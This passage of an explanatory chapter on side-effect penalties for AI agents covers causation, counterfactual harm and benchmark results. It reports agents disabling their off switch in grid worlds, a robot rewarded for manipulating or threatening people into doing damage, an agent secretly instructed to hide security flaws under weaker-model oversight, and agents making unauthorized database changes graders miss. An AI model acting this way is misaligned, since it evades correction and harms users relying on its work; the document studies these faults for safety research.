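All the penalties described so far count a change as the agent's effect if it would not have happened without the agent. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because the vase would still be whole but for the robot. The test works well when the robot is the only threat to the vase, but it gives strange results when something else would have broken the vase anyway or when the damage takes more than one agent.

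### Two robots push at once

Two delivery robots, A and B, push a vase at the same moment, and either push would have been enough to break it. To work out A's penalty, the designer predicts what would have happened if A had done nothing. B would still have broken the vase, so A's penalty is zero, and by the same reasoning so is B's.

This affects the robots' decisions. Suppose the short route through the vase saves each robot time worth 1 point, and the penalty for a broken vase is 5 points.

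| | B pushes | B goes around |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −4, B gets 0 |
| **A goes around** | A gets 0, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A goes around if it expects B to go around, but if it expects B to push, A does better by pushing too, because the vase will break either way. Both patterns are stable, but the robots earn more when they break the vase.

The zeros come from letting B act in A's baseline. If the designer removes both robots from the baseline, the vase survives, so the pair is responsible for one broken vase. One way to divide the penalty is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Whichever robot joins first adds a broken vase and the other adds nothing, so each is responsible for half. Pushing together then earns each robot $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$, and going around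 is best whatever the other robot does. In the post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, Turner guesses that a good solution might need something equivalent to the Shapley value. Calculating it can take a lot of computation, though, because ten robots have 1,024 possible combinations and the designer has to predict a separate future for each.

Philosophers and computer scientists study such cases as problems of actual causation, the question of what caused a particular event. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) changed it again. A standard example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Each passes the but-for test if the fire needed both, but neither passes if either alone was enough.

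The first two versions of the definition allow us to suppose that the arsonist had not dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same argument so is the match. The 2015 version lets us hold other facts fixed only as they really were. Under that rule, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. For the robots, this supports a joint penalty but doesn't determine each robot's share.

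### One robot gets there first

Suppose A breaks the vase at step 5, and B would otherwise have broken it at step 6. This is called pre-emption. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but nearly everyone says she broke it.

A's penalty depends on details that designers chose for other reasons. In a run of 100 steps, for example, a difference in the vase might add 1 to the penalty at each comparison.

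| Baseline | Penalty if B is absent | Penalty if B is right behind |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction, compared at every step | 96 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts ($\gamma = 0.99$) | 1 | 0.01 |

Inaction rollouts, which designers added to account for the vase falling from a high-rise, almost cancel the penalty here because they also predict that B will break the vase. That is reasonable if only the number of vases left matters, since this one would have been broken anyway. But it lets a robot destroy, with almost no penalty, anything it expects someone else to destroy soon, and it doesn't help an owner decide which robot to repair.

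Halpern's 2015 definition does identify the first robot. An action is a cause of an outcome if:

1. the action and the outcome both happened;
2. we can hold some other facts at their actual values so that, with a different action, the outcome would not have happened; and
3. the cause contains nothing superfluous.

For the two robots, the model needs to record who hit the vase as well as who pushed:

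$$\text{hit}_A = \text{push}_A, \qquad \text{hit}_B = \text{push}_B \text{ and not } \text{hit}_A, \qquad \text{broken} = \text{hit}_A \text{ or } \text{hit}_B.$$

In reality, B didn't hit an intact vase. If we hold that fact fixed and take away A's push, the vase stays whole, so A's push is a cause. If we take away B's push instead, the vase still breaks whatever we hold fixed, because A hit it, so B's push is not a cause.

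The answer depends on including the "hit" variables in the model. A model that records only the two pushes can't distinguish pre-emption from a simultaneous push. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out that one event may cause another in one causal model but not in a different model of the same situation. Halpern shows that adding variables for whether lightning, a match or both started the fire can also change the lightning from part of a cause to a cause. He considers this a feature, because someone who includes those variables presumably cares how the fire started. When a robot learns its own model, however, nobody has chosen the variables for that reason.

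### A thousand small nudges

A vase stands 100 mm from the edge of a shelf. As 1,000 robots brush past, each moves it 0.2 mm toward the edge, and it falls after 500 nudges. If any one robot had been absent, the vase would still have fallen, so no robot is penalized for breaking it. If only 500 robots had passed, each would have been necessary for the fall, and each would have received the full penalty, making 500 penalties for one vase. Adding one more robot would have reduced that total to zero.

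Elections have the same structure. When a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, no single voter could have changed the result. Eight of the winner's supporters would have had to switch to reverse it, so under Halpern's 2015 definition any eight of them together are a cause, and each supporter is part of a cause. In the vase example, the smallest such group has 501 robots.

Comparing probabilities works better if nobody knows exactly when the vase will fall. Suppose each nudge raises the chance of a fall by 0.05 percentage points, so that 1,000 nudges raise it by 50 points. With a penalty weight of 10, each robot gets a penalty of 0.005 and all of them together get the correct total of 5, half the penalty for one vase. But the agent must be able to predict a change as small as 0.05 points, and the deviation measure must not round it away. A rule that allows each robot a small amount of impact fails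 however good the predictions are, because the total allowance grows with the number of robots.

Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems of their approach. A series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their separate decisions, although no single one does. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, and refer to a post by Armstrong, *Utility vs Probability*, on how to change an AI's behavior without giving it false beliefs. Let $Y$ be the event that another AI is on, and suppose this AI can't affect $Y$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

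$$P(Y)\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid a, Y] + P(\neg Y)\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid a, \neg Y].$$

Doubling the utility $u$ in every world where $Y$ holds has the same effect on the AI's choices as doubling the odds of $Y$. If we instead multiply $u$ by zero in those worlds, the AI chooses as though the other AI were off, while still believing that the other AI is on.

The table applies this idea and the alternatives to the vase. It shows how many broken vases each robot is held responsible for, ignoring small differences in timing and position.

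| What the designer assumes about the other robots | Either push is enough | Both pushes are needed | A just before B | 1,000 nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They act as they would have without this robot | 0 each | 1 each | A 0, B 0 | 0 each |
| Their effect on the vase stays as it was | 0 each | 1 each | A 1, B 0 | 0 each |
| They are off in both futures | 1 each | 0 each | A 1, B 1 | 0 each |
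| They are off in the baseline only, as is this robot | 1 in total | 1 in total | 1 in total | 1 in total |

The patch in the third row handles simultaneous pushes, but it holds B responsible for a vase B never touched and doesn't address the nudges. Indifference presumably removes an AI's reason to spread a harmful plan across several AIs, because it no longer cares about worlds in which the others are running. But small effects that each AI causes for its own reasons still add up.

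Armstrong and Levinstein use this gap on purpose. In their example, two AIs have to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, with one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each behaves as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss and its own coordinate would have very little effect. Both therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser hits. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working, since each would then have to act on an assumption that its own observations contradict. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the indifference idea as a patch for one issue and say that a proof that no other issues remain would be very useful.

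### When people react to the agent

In Turner's post, a robot pushes a vase to the left, and a person then breaks it. The person could do this only because the robot had moved the vase. Without the robot, the vase would be whole, so the breakage counts as the robot's effect, which gives the robot a reason to restrain the person.

Holding the person's movements fixed doesn't help. In the baseline, the person makes the same movements but can't reach the vase, so it survives and the robot is still responsible. Turner designed a step-by-step comparison to leave out whatever people choose to do in response. But if people's reactions don't count, the robot can get people to do the damage. Suppose it gains 2 points from having the vase out of the way and would lose 5 for breaking it. If it persuades or threatens someone else into breaking the vase, it gains the 2 points and loses none.

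Turner suspects that there is no neat solution. A method would have to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who sees what the robot has done and decides to break a vase, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. A commenter on the post was less worried about counting reactions, arguing that preventing people from doing anything is itself a large effect, so a penalty that included reactions might just teach the agent to avoid undue influence. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without also encouraging the agent to offset its own work.

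I think an agent's effects have to include people's reactions to what it does, because excluding them would reward manipulation. This means that reactions to honest information count too. If a robot truthfully tells its owner that a vase has a toxic glaze and the owner throws it away, the comparison gives the same result as if the robot had lied.

The do-nothing future also includes people's reactions. If they see an AI sit idle, they might press the start button again, or they might decide that the design doesn't work and try another one, as Turner points out. A sufficiently similar replacement would also predict what would happen if it did nothing, and it isn't clear where this chain of predictions ends.

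### Harm and the two treatments

The counterfactual comparative account of harm is a philosophical version of the but-for test. It holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. A penalty that counts only losses has the same form, but it compares the state of the room instead of the person's well-being.

One standard objection to the counterfactual account of harm is that it overlooks harms that would have happened anyway. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The other standard objection concerns omissions. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman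 harmed him, though most people would say Batman only failed to benefit him. Bradley concluded that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with concepts that avoid such problems.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, defend the account and turn it into a formula. They compare the action taken, $a$, with a default action, $\bar a$, that whoever asks the question has to specify. If the actual outcome is $y$, the harm is

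$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\},$$

where $y^*$ runs over the outcomes that the default might have led to and $U$ is the person's utility. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Allergic patients are as likely as other patients to recover without treatment.

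| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

The two treatments have the same survival rate, but doctors prefer the first. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximizes utility will therefore cause more harm for an equal increase in benefit. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight it gets.

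They also prove that no objective based only on actions and observed outcomes can reliably do this. The theorem assumes a default action and two others, with none so good or bad that its outcome stops mattering. For any such objective, the environment can then change so that the agent may choose an action that is more harmful than an alternative and no more useful. To prove this, they construct two environments with identical outcome statistics, where one action is more harmful than the other in the first environment and less harmful in the second. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

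As with the robot that plays music to visitors, we can't tell from outcome data which environment is the real one. The survival rates alone are consistent with either treatment killing anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived. The figures of 0% and 10% come from the explanation of how each treatment works. Without that explanation, Richens and colleagues recommend using the upper limit, which is cautious but gives both treatments the same harm again.

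With a usable model, reducing harm can mean giving up little benefit. The formula was applied to a published model of the drug aripiprazole to compare each dose with no drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed \$10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that is averse to uncertain returns never makes the trade, and if its aversion is strong enough, it cancels the investment, interfering with market swings that it didn't cause. An assistant that is averse to causing harm never cancels. It makes the trade if $\lambda$, the strength of its aversion, is above about 12, and multiplies the stake by 20 if $\lambda$ is lower.

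Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by holding part of the world fixed. Suppose Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so. They find the direct harm by removing only Alice's theft and keeping Eve's actual behavior, which was to leave Bob alone.

Richens and colleagues don't apply this everywhere, and two examples show why. In the first, Alice steals \$1 from Bob, and this stops Eve from stealing \$2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Many people say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case but not in the second. Both cases have the same causal model, so no formula that uses only the model can give both answers. Richens and colleagues therefore let the person asking decide whether the effect on Eve counts.

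### A default for outcomes instead of actions

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a definition that is meant to avoid choosing causal paths case by case. It uses Halpern's definition of a cause and adds a default utility, the level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

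The heart attack now harms Batman, because it caused his death and he could expect to be alive. Robin could not expect golf clubs, so Batman didn't harm him by not giving him any. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would include the clubs, and not giving them to him would be harm. Similarly, not tipping a waiter is harm only where waiters normally receive tips. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows what people are disagreeing about.

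They also discuss a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It will crash in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the crash would have. By their definition, the car harmed Bob, but it didn't "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob objects that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had warned him. If he is right and the model includes a warning as a third option, the harm is strict.

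Beckers and colleagues criticize Richens and colleagues for comparing actions with a default action, because the default can then never be harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and does not imply moral approval. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient should compare giving the drug with giving none.

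They answer with counterexamples of their own. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, even though no choice open to the officer would have saved him.

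In another counterexample, Alice steals money from Bob, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up as well off as he expected, so Alice did him no harm under the natural default. Because the definition considers every alternative action, treatment 1 counts as causing harm. With the numbers above, 16% of patients die under treatment 1 but would have lived under treatment 2.

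Each side has found real faults in the other's definition. I think the default action is more practical for a side-effects penalty, because the designer already has a default policy that supplies it. Checking every alternative and every set of facts to hold fixed also quickly becomes infeasible. Beckers and colleagues accept this but expect the models people use for questions of harm to be small.

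### The death it could have prevented

A robot carrying a box passes a man who has collapsed. It could call an ambulance, and he would live. If the baseline assumes that the robot does nothing, he dies in the baseline.

| What the robot does about the man | Only losses count | All changes count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores him | no penalty | no penalty |
| Calls an ambulance | no penalty | penalty |

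The penalty never gives the robot a reason to help, and it discourages helping if it counts all changes. This fits Vika's comparison of doing nothing to never being deployed. The reader who had questioned her about the baseline felt that killing someone by doing nothing was different from not saving them. She answered that part of this feeling comes from the word "killing", and asked whether the question would remain if he instead said "someone dying while you are doing nothing".

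A practical reason to side with her is that an agent held responsible for everything it could have prevented would have a reason to intervene everywhere, including in the diner's lunch. The designer can still include rescues in the task reward. Richens and colleagues likewise find that a passing bystander with no duty of care does not harm a patient by walking on, though they add that doing so may be morally reprehensible.

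The argument is weaker when someone is relying on the agent. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who should have administered a treatment and didn't. The natural default there is to treat, so doing nothing counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues mention a neighbor who promises to water your plants and forgets. Standard definitions of causation allow a failure to act to be a cause, so the neighbor's forgetting can be a cause of the plants' death. A designer can build such duties into the agent's default policy, but has to know what they are.

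The "doing nothing" and "never deployed" baselines can also lead to different answers. Suppose a hospital replaces its night nurse with a monitoring robot, and the robot ignores an alarm. Compared with an idle robot, it changed nothing. But if the robot had never been deployed, a nurse would probably have heard the alarm. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumor. The family compares the patient's death with what would have happened if a human doctor had read the scan and found the tumor. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes the policy could have produced.

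## Testing whether a penalty behaves as intended

An agent may leave a diner's sushi alone because its penalty works, or because the dish was never in its way. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary runs, so they build small worlds where a particular fault would benefit the agent and see whether the agent commits it. They also keep a score that the agent never sees, which measures how well it did what the designer actually wanted.

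The original experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and most used grid worlds with a few dozen states. The agents learned by trial and error, with no prior information about vases or people. The results are good evidence about which behavior a penalty rewards, but weak evidence about how often a current language-model agent would behave that way.

### Three baselines and three measures

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures. They used the sushi restaurant to test for interference, the vase on the conveyor belt to test for offsetting, and the box world to test for a penalty that ignores the size of the damage. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds, and scaled the hidden score so that 1 meant the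 desired behavior and 0 meant the fault.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | fail | pass | pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass only without discounting | fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass only without discounting and if only losses count | pass |
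| Inaction | Attainable utility | pass | fail, or mixed if only losses count | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | pass | pass | pass |

An agent with no penalty at all scored 0.98 in the vase world, 0.8 in the restaurant and 0 in the box world. Only the box world, then, tests whether a penalty prevents damage. The other two mainly test whether it causes new damage, and a designer who ran only those might conclude that the best penalty is none. (The unpenalized agent lost some points in the restaurant because both routes to its goal were equally long, and it sometimes took the one through the sushi.)

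The researchers kept the best of eight penalty weights, so a "pass" means only that at least one weight helped, and a "fail" means that none did.

Some passes may also be misleading. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the restaurant test only because the penalty is stuck at its maximum. Attainable utility with the inaction baseline sometimes avoided offsetting when it counted only losses. This surprised the researchers, who thought the agent had probably not finished learning. The test can't distinguish an agent that hasn't yet found a loophole from one that has no reason to use it.

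### Changing one part at a time

Turner and colleagues ran a different kind of comparison in 2019. They started with a full version of attainable utility, which used the stepwise baseline, counted all changes and predicted delayed effects nine steps ahead. They then replaced one design choice at a time, a procedure called ablation, and ran each version in five grid worlds:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner for good.
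- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable its off switch.
- In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, it can block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent usually earned 1 point for finishing its task, and the hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect. Finishing without the side effect therefore scored 1, doing nothing scored 0, and finishing with the side effect scored −1. In Correction, the agent couldn't finish the task without disabling the switch, so the best possible score was 0.

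| Version | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Only losses count | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No model to predict delayed effects | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
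| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to stop the pallet, and the agent with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. Each version differs from the full method only in its baseline, so the table shows that its fault comes from the baseline.

The row for relative reachability is harder to interpret because the tested version used an inaction baseline and counted only losses. Those two choices alone cause both of its failures. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on all changes. The 2018 results support part of this, since it passed with that baseline in all three of those worlds.

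Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the off switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, while Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it. The difference is probably due to the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.67 and reported that this agent spared the switch only at weights above 1. Krakovna and colleagues searched weights up to 300. With Turner and colleagues' scaling, an agent with a weight above 1 never finishes its task, so it may spare the switch only because it has stopped pursuing the task. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without the weight and the task score.

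Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed every test in the first table, and the full method passed every test in the second. But these tests cover only the faults that their worlds were built to expose, and none of the worlds contained a door that the agent had left open. The stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to close such a door. Krakovna and colleagues found this fault in 2020 by working through an example on paper, after the experiments had favored the stepwise baseline.

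### Adding a baseline to a learned reward

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task reward, which an agent gets for staying able to do other tasks, with and without a baseline. The table gives the average number of faults per episode over the last 1,000 episodes. In the rows marked "learned", a neural network estimated the values of future tasks, and each result is an average over 50 random seeds.

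| Extra reward | Dishes taken | Vases hit | Boxes cornered | Boxes stuck, of two | Boxes stuck, of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Adding the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode but left side effects unchanged. The lack of change is expected in worlds where vases and boxes move only when the agent moves them, because the baseline has no outside changes to filter out. The baseline keeps the agent from interfering, but it doesn't correct a poor estimate of the damage.

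The remaining faults seem to come from the network, because the exact version with a baseline had none in any world where it could run. An interference rate of 5% might be acceptable for sushi but too high for a robot that works near people's medicine.

The route through the sushi was the longer one, unlike in 2018, so an agent with no extra reward never took it. Any interference must therefore come from the extra reward, which makes this a cleaner test.

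### A larger and messier world

Simple grid worlds let researchers isolate one fault at a time, but the side effect is nearly always a single object in a known place. *SafeLife 1.0* is a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbors it has. Disturbing one cell can disrupt a whole pattern many steps later. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife to test the attainable utility penalty in worlds with billions of states.

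The agent earned points for growing gray cells in marked places or for removing red cells. Its reward did not depend on the green cells, which stood for everything it should leave alone. At the end of an episode, the researchers computed a hidden score by comparing the green cells with the pattern they would have formed over the same number of steps without the agent's interference. This inaction baseline differed from the one in the agent's penalty, which compared each action with doing nothing for one step. The separate measure matters because an agent graded by its own penalty would appear to do well even if it caused side effects that the penalty did not detect.

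The penalty used a single auxiliary goal that nobody chose by hand. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress what it saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large, and the penalty discouraged actions that changed the agent's ability to do so.

For each task, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and trained agents with five random seeds on each set. They compared the penalized agent with an unpenalized agent that used the same learning algorithm, and with an agent penalized for each cell that differed from its starting state.

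| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow cells, easy | 28% | higher | few side effects, but less reward than attainable utility |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about equal | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Grow cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Grow cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

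Only the last task, in which new yellow cells appeared at random, had a source of change besides the agent. In the other three, the starting state was nearly the same as the do-nothing future, and the simple penalty protected the green cells about as well as attainable utility or better. In the last task, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and rarely achieved anything. This fits the earlier rule that a starting-state baseline suits a world that doesn't change on its own.

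Surprisingly, a penalty can raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have sped up learning by acting as a hint. A penalty can't improve on the best possible policy for the task, but these agents hadn't found that policy.

The researchers evaluated the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as the number of training levels grew. But at every number of levels tested, even the worst penalized setting did less damage than no penalty. Raising the penalty's weight far enough made the agent stop moving. A version that took its auxiliary goal from a random formula instead of the trained network worked well only in the task with random cells.

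### When the damage is the right thing to do

All these tests treat a side effect as something to avoid. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* tested a case where avoiding it is wrong. Its grid world is based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In one version, a vat with a person inside is on the agent's shortest route.

An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal smashed a vat and freed the person inside in 98.7% of episodes, because the vat was in its way. Adding a side-effects penalty kept the vat intact in 99.7% of episodes but cut the rescue rate to 0.3%. Counting only broken vats would have missed the drop in rescues and made the penalty look successful. A separate reward for the person's situation brought the rescue rate back up to 99.8%.

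### Setting the weight while the agent works

Language-model agents rarely have a table of states or a simulator, so the grid-world methods don't apply directly. Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps the form of attainable utility but replaces its value functions with scores from other models.

1. The main agent lists several possible actions and gives each one a utility $U(a)$. The list includes a baseline action, $a_0$, which is a cautious choice.
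2. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, score every action on the list.
3. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline action:

$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

4. The agent takes the action with the highest $U(a) - \lambda_t \Delta(a)$, where $\lambda_t$ is the penalty weight at that moment.
5. Someone reports the loss $\ell_t$, which runs from 0 for no harm to 1, and the weight changes to

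$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.3. A harmful action raises the weight by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so the weight holds steady when one action in twenty does harm, which is the 5% rate the designer will accept.

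The method comes with a guarantee. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a weight high enough that the agent always takes the baseline action. After $n$ actions, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, the starting weight is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the second term is 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary picks. It assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that somebody observes the losses. Delays in reporting losses loosen the bound a little, and systematic errors in the reports can shift the rate permanently.

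The first experiment used 300 real software issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, each with a different limit on how long it could work. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The baseline action was to accept the quickest patch, which never contained a planted flaw. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers, and each saw the patch and four random files.

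| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The realized rate follows the target closely, which no fixed weight in the earlier experiments could guarantee. This doesn't establish that the trade is worthwhile. At the 5% target, the system solved about 7 more issues than the baseline action alone and accepted 15 patches with security flaws. Because the weight falls after every harmless action, the agent tends to cause harm at whatever rate the designer allows.

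The second experiment used text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. In one game, a 10% target cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, the rate fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

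Overman and Bayati also tried four ways of choosing the baseline action in the software test. With a 10% target, the rate of flawed patches stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. The rate was robust to the choice of baseline because the weight adjusts to compensate. A stable rate therefore doesn't show that the baseline is right, since a poor one could block useful patches while the rate stays on target.

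One experiment compared an adjustable penalty weight with a fixed one in a grid world where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. On a 70-step summer run, the agent with the fixed weight had a harm score of 88, against 61 for the agent with the adjustable weight. On a winter run, the agent with the fixed weight scored 33, while the agent with the adjustable weight scored 55 and visited almost twice as many squares. An adjustable weight makes the agent more cautious where the risk is high, but it doesn't reduce harm everywhere.

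The comparison restarts from the current situation at every decision, as with the stepwise baseline. If the agent has already left a door open, an overseer scores both the next action and the baseline action in a house with an open door. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because there may be no recovering from the first one. The method also depends on somebody discovering the losses. In the software test, the researchers knew which patches had flaws because they had requested the flawed ones.

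### Comparing a database before and after

In software, unlike in a real room, testers can copy a small digital world, let the agent work in it, and list every difference afterwards. *AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) provides nine imitation apps, including a shop and a payment service, with about 100 fictitious users and 750 tasks. Its grader runs tests on the final database, so the agent can do the job in any order, and the tests also check for unexpected changes. The database has 101 tables and 370,000 rows, according to *ProST* (2025), which used the benchmark to train small models. A grader that checked only the rows a task mentions would leave nearly all of the database unexamined.

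*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies a stricter rule to 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It compares snapshots taken before and after each run, ignoring a few fields such as timestamps. The run fails if any record was added, deleted or altered in a way the task description doesn't account for. The baseline is therefore the starting state, which works because each run has its own sealed copy where only the agent changes anything. Ignoring timestamps serves the same purpose as leaving the wall clock out of a robot's penalty.

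For 507 business cases, such as refunds and insurance claims, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead compares the final database with a "golden" state, which is how the records should look after the job is done correctly. This baseline is also a hypothetical future, but one in which a good agent acted rather than nobody, so the refund itself no longer counts as a change, while a duplicate support ticket does. This method requires somebody to specify the correct outcome for every case.

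Some graders have no baseline for side effects. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), an agent succeeds if its changes include all the required ones, so deleting an unrelated record wouldn't affect the result. On one task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused damage in 20 runs, and the environment's own grader passed 18 of them. That grader checked a status field, but the agents had altered descriptions, plans and notes. A comparison of the whole database found the damage.

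*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks the agent's actions, not just the final state. For each of 201 office tasks, it lists the changes the user has authorized and compares them with every change the agent makes. This catches changes that the agent later reverses. For example, if the agent moves a meeting and then moves it back, the guests receive two notices, but a before-and-after comparison could find nothing wrong.

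Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that met the goal, the rate was 12.8%, but it drops to 4.1% without the deliberately ambiguous requests, where the right response was to ask a question and the grader had no goal to check. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% of all runs, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks.

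An authorization list can be too strict because it can exclude changes that a thoughtful human assistant might make, such as adding a note to a linked ticket. Three people reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the grader on 72 of those. Requiring the agent to confirm its actions cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

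| Benchmark | Baseline in effect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Starting state plus the changes the task allows | Changes that its tests don't cover |
| Agent-Diff | Starting state plus the changes the task requires | Changes the agent made and then reversed |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | The state after a correct run | Changes the agent made and then reversed |
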